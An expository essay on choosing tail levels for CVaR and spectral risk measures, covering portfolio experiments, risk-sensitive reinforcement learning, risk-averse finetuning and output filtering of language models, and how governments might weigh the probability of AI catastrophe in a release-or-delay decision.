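The second test used a portfolio of shares in 66 large American companies, with simulated returns based on four years of prices. The goal was to maximize expected return while keeping CVaR at level 0.975 within a 5% loss. Anderson and colleagues solved this problem directly from 1,000 simulated returns and also indirectly, through level 0.95, then checked both portfolios on 200 new data sets. They did this 50 times for each of three tail shapes.

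| Result on new data | Heaviest tails | Medium tails | Lightest tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour had the higher average return | 86% of runs | 56% | 48% |
| Its return was significantly higher | 68% of runs | 48% | 30% |
| CVaR at 0.975, direct solution | 6.17% loss | 5.60% | 5.37% |
| CVaR at 0.975, detour | 6.16% loss | 5.57% | 5.34% |
| Detour's CVaR was significantly lower | 52% of runs | 60% | 70% |

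With heavy tails, the indirect method usually earned more at the same risk, and with lighter tails it slightly reduced the risk. But both portfolios exceeded the 5% limit on new data, by almost a quarter when tails were heaviest. Optimisation tends to select shares that happened to avoid large losses in the sample, so it underestimates the risk. This error is far larger than the difference between the two methods. The simulated shares also moved independently, whereas real shares tend to fall together in a crisis.

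The investor in this experiment cared about level 0.975 throughout and used 0.95 only as a means to that end. Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*, completely separate the investor's preference from the choice of measure used for estimation. They assume that returns follow a bell curve whose width varies at random, which allows for heavy tails. For a fixed target return, every spectral measure then has the same optimal portfolio, much as Rockafellar and Uryasev found for CVaR with normal losses. The measures differ only in how much the estimated portfolio changes from one sample to the next.

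Zhou and Yuan look for the risk measure whose portfolio changes least. This measure spreads its weight over a continuous range of levels, so no single CVaR level between 0 and 1 is the most efficient. They stress that it is a statistical tool and does not estimate the investor's attitude to risk. The same caution applies to any study that recommends a level such as 0.95 because it performed well on new data. That performance may reflect the sample size and the shape of the tail, in which case it is no guide to how cautious anyone should be.

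### A level that changes during the plan

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that plans over many steps can apply the same CVaR level afresh at every step, or apply it once to the total reward as seen from the start. Applying it at every step can produce a series of choices that is not the best plan under any single measure of the total reward. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses the total reward as seen from the start and extends this approach from CVaR to spectral measures.

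If the agent applies its level once, at the start, the level that describes its later choices changes as results come in, as in the earlier example of the plan under review. The initial tail contains the outcomes whose total reward is below some cut-off. At a later step, the agent has already earned part of the total, and the new tail fraction is the chance that it will earn less than it still needs to reach the cut-off. The level rises after good luck, because this chance shrinks, and falls after bad luck. Once the cut-off is out of reach, the agent maximises its expected reward.

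Moghimi and Ku give an example with ten equally likely total rewards: 7, 9, 12, 20, 21, 27, 30, 32, 39 and 46. The agent initially gives a weight of 0.6 to CVaR at level 0.75 (the worst 25% of outcomes) and 0.4 to CVaR at level 0.20 (the worst 80%). The cut-offs for these levels are 12 and 39, respectively. Some steps later, the agent has earned 5 and multiplies further rewards by a discount factor of 0.8. Before discounting, the further reward is equally likely to be 5, 6, 8, 14, 15, 17, 21, 25, 28 or 35.

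The agent needs another 8.75 to reach 12 in total, and three of the ten possible rewards fall short of this, so the worst 25% becomes the worst 30%, or level 0.70. It needs another 42.5 to reach 39, and all ten rewards fall short, so the worst 80% becomes all outcomes, or level 0. The weights change in proportion to the tail fractions, from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.30/0.25 = 0.72 and from 0.4 to 0.4 × 1/0.80 = 0.50. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.59 and 0.41.

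The changes can be much larger. In a simulated market, Moghimi and Ku followed one run of an agent trained at level 0.5. Its level was 0.83 after the first of ten steps, fell to 0.18 by the eighth, and rose to 0.92 a step later. Someone who saw only the eighth step would think the agent almost indifferent to risk, although its original objective had never changed.

This also affects the planning method of Chow and colleagues, which tracks the current level as part of the agent's state. Moghimi and Ku cite a 2023 result by Hau and colleagues that such methods can fail to find the best plan, so they use the changing level only to interpret an agent after training.

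The next table gives their results for the simulated market, where prices tend to return to an average. Each row shows an agent trained for a different objective, and each figure is an average over several training runs.

| Objective in training | Average reward | Average of the worst half | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| Level 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
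| Level 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Half level 0, half level 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

Training at level 0.8 instead of level 0 lowers average reward by 0.87 and improves the worst fifth by 1.15. The mixture keeps over three quarters of the average reward and halves the loss in the worst fifth. Each of the four agents scores best on the objective it trained for, including the mixture if we average the first and last columns. The experiment therefore shows the tradeoff at each level, but choosing an agent still requires a prior view about which column matters.

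An agent that reapplied the same level at every step did worse in some cases than one that applied it once. At level 0.5, it averaged 0.14 in the worst half of outcomes, about half the other agent's average.

In a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, training at a higher level did not improve even the worst outcomes. The agent trained at level 0.8 averaged −13.5 in the worst fifth of landings, compared with −8.1 for the agent trained at level 0 and −2.9 for the mixture. These figures varied widely between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, Moghimi and Ku point to a known weakness of CVaR called blindness to success. An agent that learns only from its worst outcomes gets little information about how to do well, and may never find actions that would improve those outcomes too.

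Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several plans can share the best possible CVaR, even when the agent has a perfect model of its environment, because CVaR ignores the better outcomes. Rigter proposes choosing the plan among these with the highest expected reward.

### Leaving the level to the operator

Since no experiment can pick the level, a developer might leave it open. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, give the example of an engineer who trains a medical model on data from several European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. At level 0, CVaR is the model's average error across hospitals, and near level 1 it is the model's error in the hospital where it does worst. The engineer doesn't know which error the doctors will care about.

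Imprecise learning trains a model that takes the tail level as an extra input, so a user such as a doctor can set the level after training. At each step, the training program considers many levels and searches for a change that improves the model at some of them without making it worse at any other.

Singh, Chau and colleagues score each model by its maximum regret. For each level that an operator might choose, they compare the model's CVaR with that of a model trained for that level, and take the largest shortfall. On simulated data, the maximum regret was 0.87 for imprecise learning, 2.01 for a model trained on the worst case and 6.18 for one trained on the average. On hourly records of bicycle rentals, it was 0.42, 0.66 and 4.81, respectively.

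At high levels, the open model even beat models trained specifically for those levels. Training only at a high level ignores data from the easier settings, whereas the open model can also learn from lower levels. The bicycle data had only four training settings, one for each season of the first year. At every level above 0.75, the training objective therefore depends only on the worst season, so changing the level within the top quarter of the operator's scale doesn't affect it.

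Another test used images of handwritten digits in which colour was a helpful clue in some settings and a misleading one in others. In three test settings, the open model was right 96%, 70% and 70% of the time, compared with 96%, 59% and 28% for ordinary training. The open model's figures assume that the operator uses level 0 in the first setting and a level near 1 in the other two, so someone who didn't know which setting they were in couldn't count on the same results.

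Singh, Chau and colleagues acknowledge that operators may not know how risk-averse they are, and that asking them may produce a range of levels instead of one. Training for every level also takes more computation than training for one. The operator is often not the person who would bear the loss, as in the medical example, where the doctor sets the level but errors harm the patient.

### Training language models on their worst outputs

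Developers of language models usually train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Training aims to maximize the average score, so many good answers can make up for a rare harmful one.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average with CVaR when finetuning two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. To guard against the same blindness to success, the method uses all the answers early in training and moves to its final level later, so that the model learns to write successful answers as well as harmless ones.

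Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the same approach to language models that imprecise learning takes to prediction. They argue that no single level is likely to suit every use. Medical advice, legal help and disaster management call for attention to very rare failures, but the same caution would make casual conversation or creative writing less helpful and less varied. Their argument supports varying the level with the stakes but doesn't give a specific level for any use.

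One study tested a model that accepts the level as an input. Building the level into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it into the prompt. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a single adjustable model closely matched models trained separately for each level. The researchers also prove that the adjustable model's shortfall at a level it never trained on is at most its shortfall at the levels it trained on, plus an amount proportional to the spacing between those levels.

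Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, then take the ordinary average over prompts. The method therefore guards against a rare harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, but raising the level adds no caution about rare prompts that reliably lead to harm. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces an answer with a loss of 1,000, and all other answers have zero loss. At every level, CVaR is 1,000 for that prompt and zero for the rest, so the average over prompts is 0.1, the same as the expected loss. CVaR at 0.99 over all prompts and answers together would be 10. The losses are also scores from a reward model, so dangers that this model fails to detect do not enter the tail.

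Stochastic dominance avoids the need to choose a level. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes it for language models to control all spectral measures at once. If one model's losses dominate another's in the sense described earlier, people who use different levels would agree on which model is safer. But the developer then has to choose a model to compare with, and in many pairs neither model will dominate the other.

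### Certifying a limit on harm

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and filter its answers. They have the model write several answers to each prompt and use an automatic scorer to discard those that look most harmful. They ask people to rate the answers to a sample of prompts, then choose the loosest filter that keeps an upper estimate of the risk within a set limit. The risk can be CVaR at any level or another weighted average of quantiles. Unlike in the training method above, it is measured over prompts and answers together.

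With enough rated prompts, the limit holds with any chosen confidence, such as 95%, even if the automatic scorer often disagrees with people. But later prompts must resemble the rated ones, and a determined attacker can choose prompts that don't. The method also assumes that the ratings have a maximum, so on a scale that ends at "very toxic", an insult and instructions that lead to many deaths have the same loss if both receive the top rating.

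Chen and colleagues give a refusal a harm rating of zero, so a developer can meet any limit by letting the model refuse every prompt. They note that if the model must answer, the cost of meeting the limit rises as the limit tightens and can grow without bound.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) shows how the level affects the amount of data needed in a wireless network. A base station aimed its signal at a user whose position was uncertain, and the loss was the share of the channel's capacity that the station failed to use. Farzaneh and Simeone wanted 95% confidence that CVaR at level 0.80 was at most 0.25. With 12,000 measurements, their method stayed within this limit in all 500 trials, while another method, designed to control a form of VaR, exceeded it in 53.4% of them.

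Their guarantee adds a safety margin to the estimated risk. The margin is proportional to the largest possible penalty, which is 1/(1 − α) for losses between 0 and 1, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. With 12,000 measurements, the margin is about 0.08 at level 0.80. At level 0.99 it would be 1.6, which is more than the largest possible loss and therefore too large to certify anything. Reducing it to 0.08 would take 400 times as many measurements, or 4.8 million. Sharper statistical methods could lower that figure, but a tester would still need enough data to observe the rare harm.

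## Justifying a level for AI catastrophe

A company certifying a language model can keep collecting its answers until rare harms show up, but nobody can collect examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-designed pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A tail level for such a catastrophe has to rest mostly on argument, and AI companies, regulators and insurers have so far offered very little of it.

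### What AI risk documents measure

AI risk documents that quantify harm usually use expected harm, which is CVaR at level 0. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds at which AI companies would have to add safeguards. For the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons, they base the thresholds on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack, then subtract the harm attackers would do without AI. They also scale the result by how easily people can get the model, so a model anyone can download may count for more than one available only through the developer's service. For AI systems that automate AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead of harm.

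The companies' thresholds are vaguer. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risks as those that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

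Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break an attack into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step and the damage at the end, and simulate the total over a year. They want to state, for example, that if a model scores above some mark on a test, the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. The 90% measures how sure the experts are about the average damage, so it is not a tail level. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a system for monitoring AI after release, also define risk as the expected harm over a stated period. They want this expected harm to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ.

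A few papers do use tail measures. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, defines VaR and expected shortfall for businesses that use AI in a chain of tasks, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. He gives 0.95 and 0.99 only as example levels. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies CVaR to diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, at a level close to 1 that the user fixes in advance.

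*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists VaR and CVaR among the standard ways of expressing risk, but finds little research on risk measures for the most capable AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to report risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, but Ziosi and colleagues say it lacks specific guidance on how to present the estimates. If a developer reported a full distribution, the regulator could calculate CVaR at any level, so the developer wouldn't have to choose one.

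*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on models based on past claims, and calls on the industry to build models of AI catastrophes. No AI company, regulator or insurer appears to have published a tail level for AI catastrophe with a reason for it.

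### Published estimates of the probability

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question didn't specify a time period. The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 10% for one and 5% for the others, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

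*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement adds little evidence, since the models probably learned from many of the same texts.

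Other estimates use different outcomes and periods. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds about 24 types of AI risk. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments add no new safeguards. They put it at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The paper also cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

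The table shows whether CVaR saturates at four levels for each estimate, treating the catastrophe as a single loss.

| Estimate | Period | Probability | Level 0.60 | Level 0.90 | Level 0.975 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | This century | 3% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers, median | Not stated | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language models, median | Not stated | 10% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
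| Anthropic's head of alignment science | 10 years | Over 10% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers, mean | Not stated | 16.2% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panel, dangerous capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audience at a Harvard event, mean | Not stated | 50.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the danger, so its answers don't represent a wider group. Even without that row, every estimate saturates CVaR at 0.975, the level banks use. A safety programme that cut the probability from 21.5% to 3% would leave CVaR at that level unchanged.

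Some estimates are lower than the tournament's 3%. Estimates from superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions) and AI experts differ about tenfold. A tenth of 3% is 0.3%, which is too low to saturate CVaR at any of the four levels.

The annual probability depends on the forecast's period as much as on the forecaster. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which is still just enough to saturate CVaR at 0.99. The 21.5% over five years is 4.7% a year, but 3% over the rest of the century is only about 0.04% a year. The researchers' 5% can't be converted in this way because the question had no period. The probabilities can also refer to different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote them mean literal extinction, while others include milder disasters.

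### A choice between release and delay

Suppose a government can allow a company to release a powerful AI system now or require more safety work first. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 5% with immediate release and 4% after the delay. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. The delay causes a loss of 20 with certainty, for example because new medical treatments arrive later.

| Level α | CVaR of releasing now | CVaR of delaying | Lower CVaR |
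|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | Release |
| 0.40 | 83 | 87 | Release |
| 0.60 | 125 | 120 | Delay |
| 0.90 | 500 | 420 | Delay |
| 0.975 | 1,000 | 1,020 | Release |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,020 | Release |

Delay has a lower CVaR than releasing now at levels between 0.50 and about 0.96. Delay costs 20 and reduces expected loss by 10, so it isn't worth the cost below 0.50, where the multiplier is less than 2. At 0.96 and above, the CVaR of releasing now is at its maximum of 1,000. Someone who minimises expected loss and someone who uses level 0.99 would therefore both release the system now.

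There are at least five ways to argue for a level, and this example shows what each would imply.

### Keeping the rule sensitive to the probability

A rule for comparing safety measures has to be sensitive to changes in the probability of catastrophe. The tail fraction should therefore be at least as large as the highest probability being compared. That probability is 5% in the example, so the level should be at most 0.95. To cover the expert panel's 21.5%, the level should be at most 0.785.

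This argument is sound, and under most published estimates it rules out the levels that financial regulators use. But it sets only an upper limit, which level 0 always satisfies. The limit also falls as the technology seems more dangerous, which looks perverse to anyone who thinks of a high level as cautious.

Saturation at high levels does no harm if CVaR is used only as a pass/fail test. With a limit of 100, CVaR at 0.99 rejects both a 5% and a 20% chance of catastrophe. But if all of a government's options fail, it still has to choose the least bad one, so it needs a rule that can rank them.

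### What a reasonable person could ask for

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, the government should use the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. She limits the weight of the worse half of outcomes to five times that of the better half, which allows CVaR only up to level 0.40. At that level, releasing now has the lower CVaR. Her example of a fairly cautious attitude, r(p) = p^2.5, gives a rare catastrophe the same multiplier as CVaR at level 0.60. Applying r directly to the example gives 120 for releasing now and 117 for delaying, so delaying does better. The choice therefore depends on whether a reasonable person may give catastrophe a weight of more than twice its probability, and Buchak's numbers are too speculative to settle that.

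Evidence about people's actual attitudes is mixed. Multipliers of 4 to 9 from laboratory gambles would justify the delay, but in surveys about other people's lives, most respondents showed no aversion to catastrophe, which suggests level 0. It is also unclear whose attitude should count. The principle can cover the billions of people alive now, but Mogensen's objection applies to those who will exist only if humanity survives. A seriously ill person might also prefer an early release because the delay harms them more than it harms others, even if their attitude to risk is the same.

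### Working back from a tolerated probability

Other industries set limits on the probability of disaster, and we can derive a tail level from such a limit once we also choose a limit on CVaR. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

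When a catastrophe has only one possible size, many pairs of level and limit set the same ceiling on its probability, so a government could simply state that ceiling. Perrier's toy model of sudden jumps supports this approach, because in that model, limiting the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance that the AI system crosses its critical point.

A ceiling on the probability does not help choose between the options in the example. If the 5% and 4% were annual risks, both would fail, at 500 and 400 times the nuclear industry's limit of 1 in 10,000. Whether a risk passes also depends on whose forecast is used. The tournament's 3% over the century is about 4 in 10,000 a year, which is above the nuclear limit, but a tenth of that would be below it. It is also unclear whether a limit for a single plant should apply to a disaster that could kill everyone.

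The level has a separate role when catastrophes differ in size, as they do under the laws that start at 50 deaths. But it matters little when the differences are very large, and human extinction would be about 160 million times as large as a catastrophe with 50 deaths. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction, counted as 8 billion deaths, and a 20% chance of a disaster with a million deaths. At level 0, which gives expected deaths, extinction accounts for over 99% of the total. The same is true at level 0.90, which averages the worst 10% of outcomes, so a higher level would hardly change the balance between the two dangers.

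### Allowing for estimates that are too low

Treating the multiplier as the possible error in the estimate is the most promising way to base a level on evidence, because the size of that error is a matter of fact.

Published estimates suggest by what factor someone's probability of catastrophe might be too low, but the factor depends on the starting estimate. One of the four versions of the question put to researchers produced a median of 10% instead of 5%. A possible error of a factor of 2 corresponds to level 0.50, where the two options in the example tie. Someone who starts from 0.3% and thinks 3% may be right is allowing for an error of a factor of 10 and would use level 0.90. Someone who already accepts the highest estimate has no reason to raise it and would use level 0.

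The spread between forecasters isn't the same as the size of their errors, and no record exists from which to measure those errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, and that changing the wording of expert surveys substantially changes the answers. The estimates could also be too high, but raising the level only corrects them upwards.

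A further problem is that the correction scales up the benefit of the safety work along with the danger. At level 0.90, the probabilities of 5% and 4% become 50% and 40%, so a reduction of 1 percentage point counts as 10 points. But a government that distrusts the estimates has even more reason to distrust the small difference between them. If the safety work might not help at all, the delay could cause a loss of 20 without reducing the danger.

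The European Union's code already requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty when they compare a risk with their limit, although Ziosi and colleagues say that companies often leave it out. Setting a high tail level on top of this margin would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Using a curve or a mixture

Replacing the single level with a spectrum or a mixture doesn't settle the choice between release and delay.

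| Weighting | Releasing now | Delaying | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.90 | 275 | 240 | Delay |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.99 | 525 | 540 | Release |
| Exponential, k = 70 | 970 | 959 | Delay |
| Wang, λ = 2.34 | 757 | 742 | Delay |
| Power, γ = 0.15 | 638 | 637 | Delay |

The last four weightings give nearly the same result for a catastrophe with a probability of 1%, but they differ here, and under the power curve the two options are almost equal. The half-and-half mixture at 0.99 is a poor way to express special concern about an AI catastrophe whose probability may well be several per cent, because above 1% it gives reductions in probability less weight than expected loss does.

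### Where the routes conflict

The next table collects the levels that the different arguments support for the release decision.

| Basis for the level | Level | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule must respond to changes below 5% | 0.95 or lower | Either |
| Buchak's five-to-one limit | 0.40 or lower | Release |
| Buchak's example of a cautious attitude | 0.60 | Delay |
| Tolerated probability of 1 in 10,000 | Any, with a matching limit | Neither |
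| Estimates up to 2 times too low | 0.50 | Tie |
| Estimates up to 10 times too low | 0.90 | Delay |
| Practice in banking and Swiss insurance | 0.975 and 0.99 | Release |

When the catastrophe is already likely, a rule that allows for large errors in the estimates can stop responding to changes in the probability. Because no probability exceeds 1, an estimate of 5% can be at most 20 times too low, and one of 21.5% at most 4.7 times too low. Someone who multiplies the second estimate by 10 treats the catastrophe as certain and would do the same at 15%, so they see no benefit in reducing the probability to that level.

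A level can reflect both attitude to risk and distrust of the estimates. A government might accept a multiplier of 2.5 for a reasonable person's caution and think the estimates could be 4 times too low. For a rare catastrophe, the two factors multiply to 10, which corresponds to level 0.90. Another government could reach the same level with no aversion to risk and a factor of 10 for error. If new evidence then confirmed the estimates, the first government should move to level 0.60 and the second to level 0, so officials need to record both factors along with the level.

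### Staying with expected harm

The simplest answer to these conflicts is to leave the level at 0, as Anterola and colleagues do for misuse. When the worst outcome is extinction, expected harm is enormous even without extra weight on the tail. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. If the probability fell from 5% to 4.9%, CVaR at 0.90 would fall by more than 80 million lives, and CVaR at 0.99 would not change.

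Decisions based on expected harm are also more consistent as the probability rises. Suppose safety work always cuts the probability by a fifth and costs 20, as in the example. Under expected harm, the work is worthwhile whenever the initial probability is above 10%. Under CVaR at 0.90, it is worthwhile only between 1% and about 12%, so an official would require it at 5% and drop it at 20%. Expected harms from separate sources also add up, so Banerjee and Raju can divide a total risk budget between an AI system's data, hardware and models. By contrast, the sum of separate CVaRs can be much larger than the CVaR of the whole.

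The main objection to minimizing expected harm is that averages suit repeated gambles, while humanity can go extinct only once. In the example, level 0 accepts an extra percentage point of extinction risk to avoid a delay whose loss is 2% of the loss from extinction. A defender of expected harm can reply that anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks extinction is worse than the example assumes. If the loss from extinction were 2,000 instead of 1,000 and the loss from delay were still 20, the two options would tie at level 0, as they now do at level 0.50. The two sides may disagree about how bad extinction is, for instance whether to count future generations, without disagreeing about risk.

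The estimate of expected harm may also be wrong, and that reply doesn't address this second problem. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges cover only uncertainty about the average. They recommend modelling tail risks separately, which is a better remedy than a higher level because it corrects the estimate of the particular danger that the model missed.

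### When the evidence is too thin for any number

Some critics reject the probabilities altogether. Shendruk argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold, and used their framework there only to identify what was missing.

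*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is even deeper for advanced AI, because analysts can't list everything that might go wrong and so don't know which events need a probability. With a new medicine, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often it occurs. Past experience also misleads analysts, because people tend to assume that the worst disaster they have seen is about the worst that can happen.

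Their remedy is to imagine disasters systematically. A US government programme already requires insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and Carpenter and colleagues would extend this approach to AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and an independent group of insurance underwriters would assign probabilities and losses to them. Decision makers would then combine the results into a distribution. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reveal neglected dangers and to reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague story may look less likely once someone has to fill in the details. They accept that it can't remove all the uncertainty. The underwriters would have no experience of extinction, and Trout and colleagues expect disasters such as loss of control over AI to need special arrangements, including government backstops.

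A government that refuses to use numbers still has to choose, however. If it allows the release, it has decided that reducing the risk by one percentage point isn't worth a loss of 20. The critics have a stronger case against precise levels. It makes little sense to argue about whether the level should be 0.975 or 0.99 when estimates of the probability range from 0.3% to over 20%. Thin evidence can still justify a safeguard that causes little loss. If the delay caused a loss of 5 instead of 20, it would have the lower CVaR at every level from 0 up to about 0.96.

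### Publishing the switching level

Analysts who can't justify a level can report which levels would change the decision, and leave the choice to a body that answers to the public. For the release decision, they would report that delay has the lower CVaR at levels between 0.50 and 0.96. Most readers will find a multiplier easier to understand, so the report can say that delay is better if catastrophe should count for between 2 and about 24 times its probability. It should also explain why the range has these limits. Below 2, the loss from delay exceeds the weighted reduction in risk. Above 24, CVaR reflects little or none of the reduction, so a lower CVaR for releasing now is not evidence that doing so is safe.

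The range depends on the estimated probability, so the analysts should repeat the calculation for several estimates. In the next table, the delay again costs 20 and cuts the probability by a fifth.

| Probability if released now | Probability after the delay | Levels at which delay has the lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.95 to 0.996 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.50 to 0.96 |
| 20% | 16% | 0 to 0.84 |

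No level lies within all three ranges, so an official can't choose one cautious level and ignore the disagreement between forecasters. If all three ranges included every reasonably defensible level, as they might for a cheaper safeguard, nobody would have to choose one.

Aviation offers a precedent for having a regulator choose the level. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the industry, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies currently set their own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. An AI regulator could make this decision instead, perhaps advised by panels of experts and members of the public, as some researchers have proposed. The regulator would need the power to inspect companies' estimates and impose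 consequences. In Anterola and colleagues' account, enforcement will have to wait until such a regulator exists.

The body could still misuse the method by looking at the range and then choosing a level that gives the answer it wants. To prevent this, it could publish the multipliers it considers reasonable, with its reasons, before it sees the figures for a particular decision.

The way analysts set up the problem also has a large effect on the range. If they spread the 5% risk and the cost of the delay evenly over ten years and judge each year separately, the range becomes roughly 0.50 to 0.996, and level 0.99 changes from supporting release to supporting delay. Analysts therefore need to publish the range together with the period, the definition of the catastrophe and the estimates behind it.
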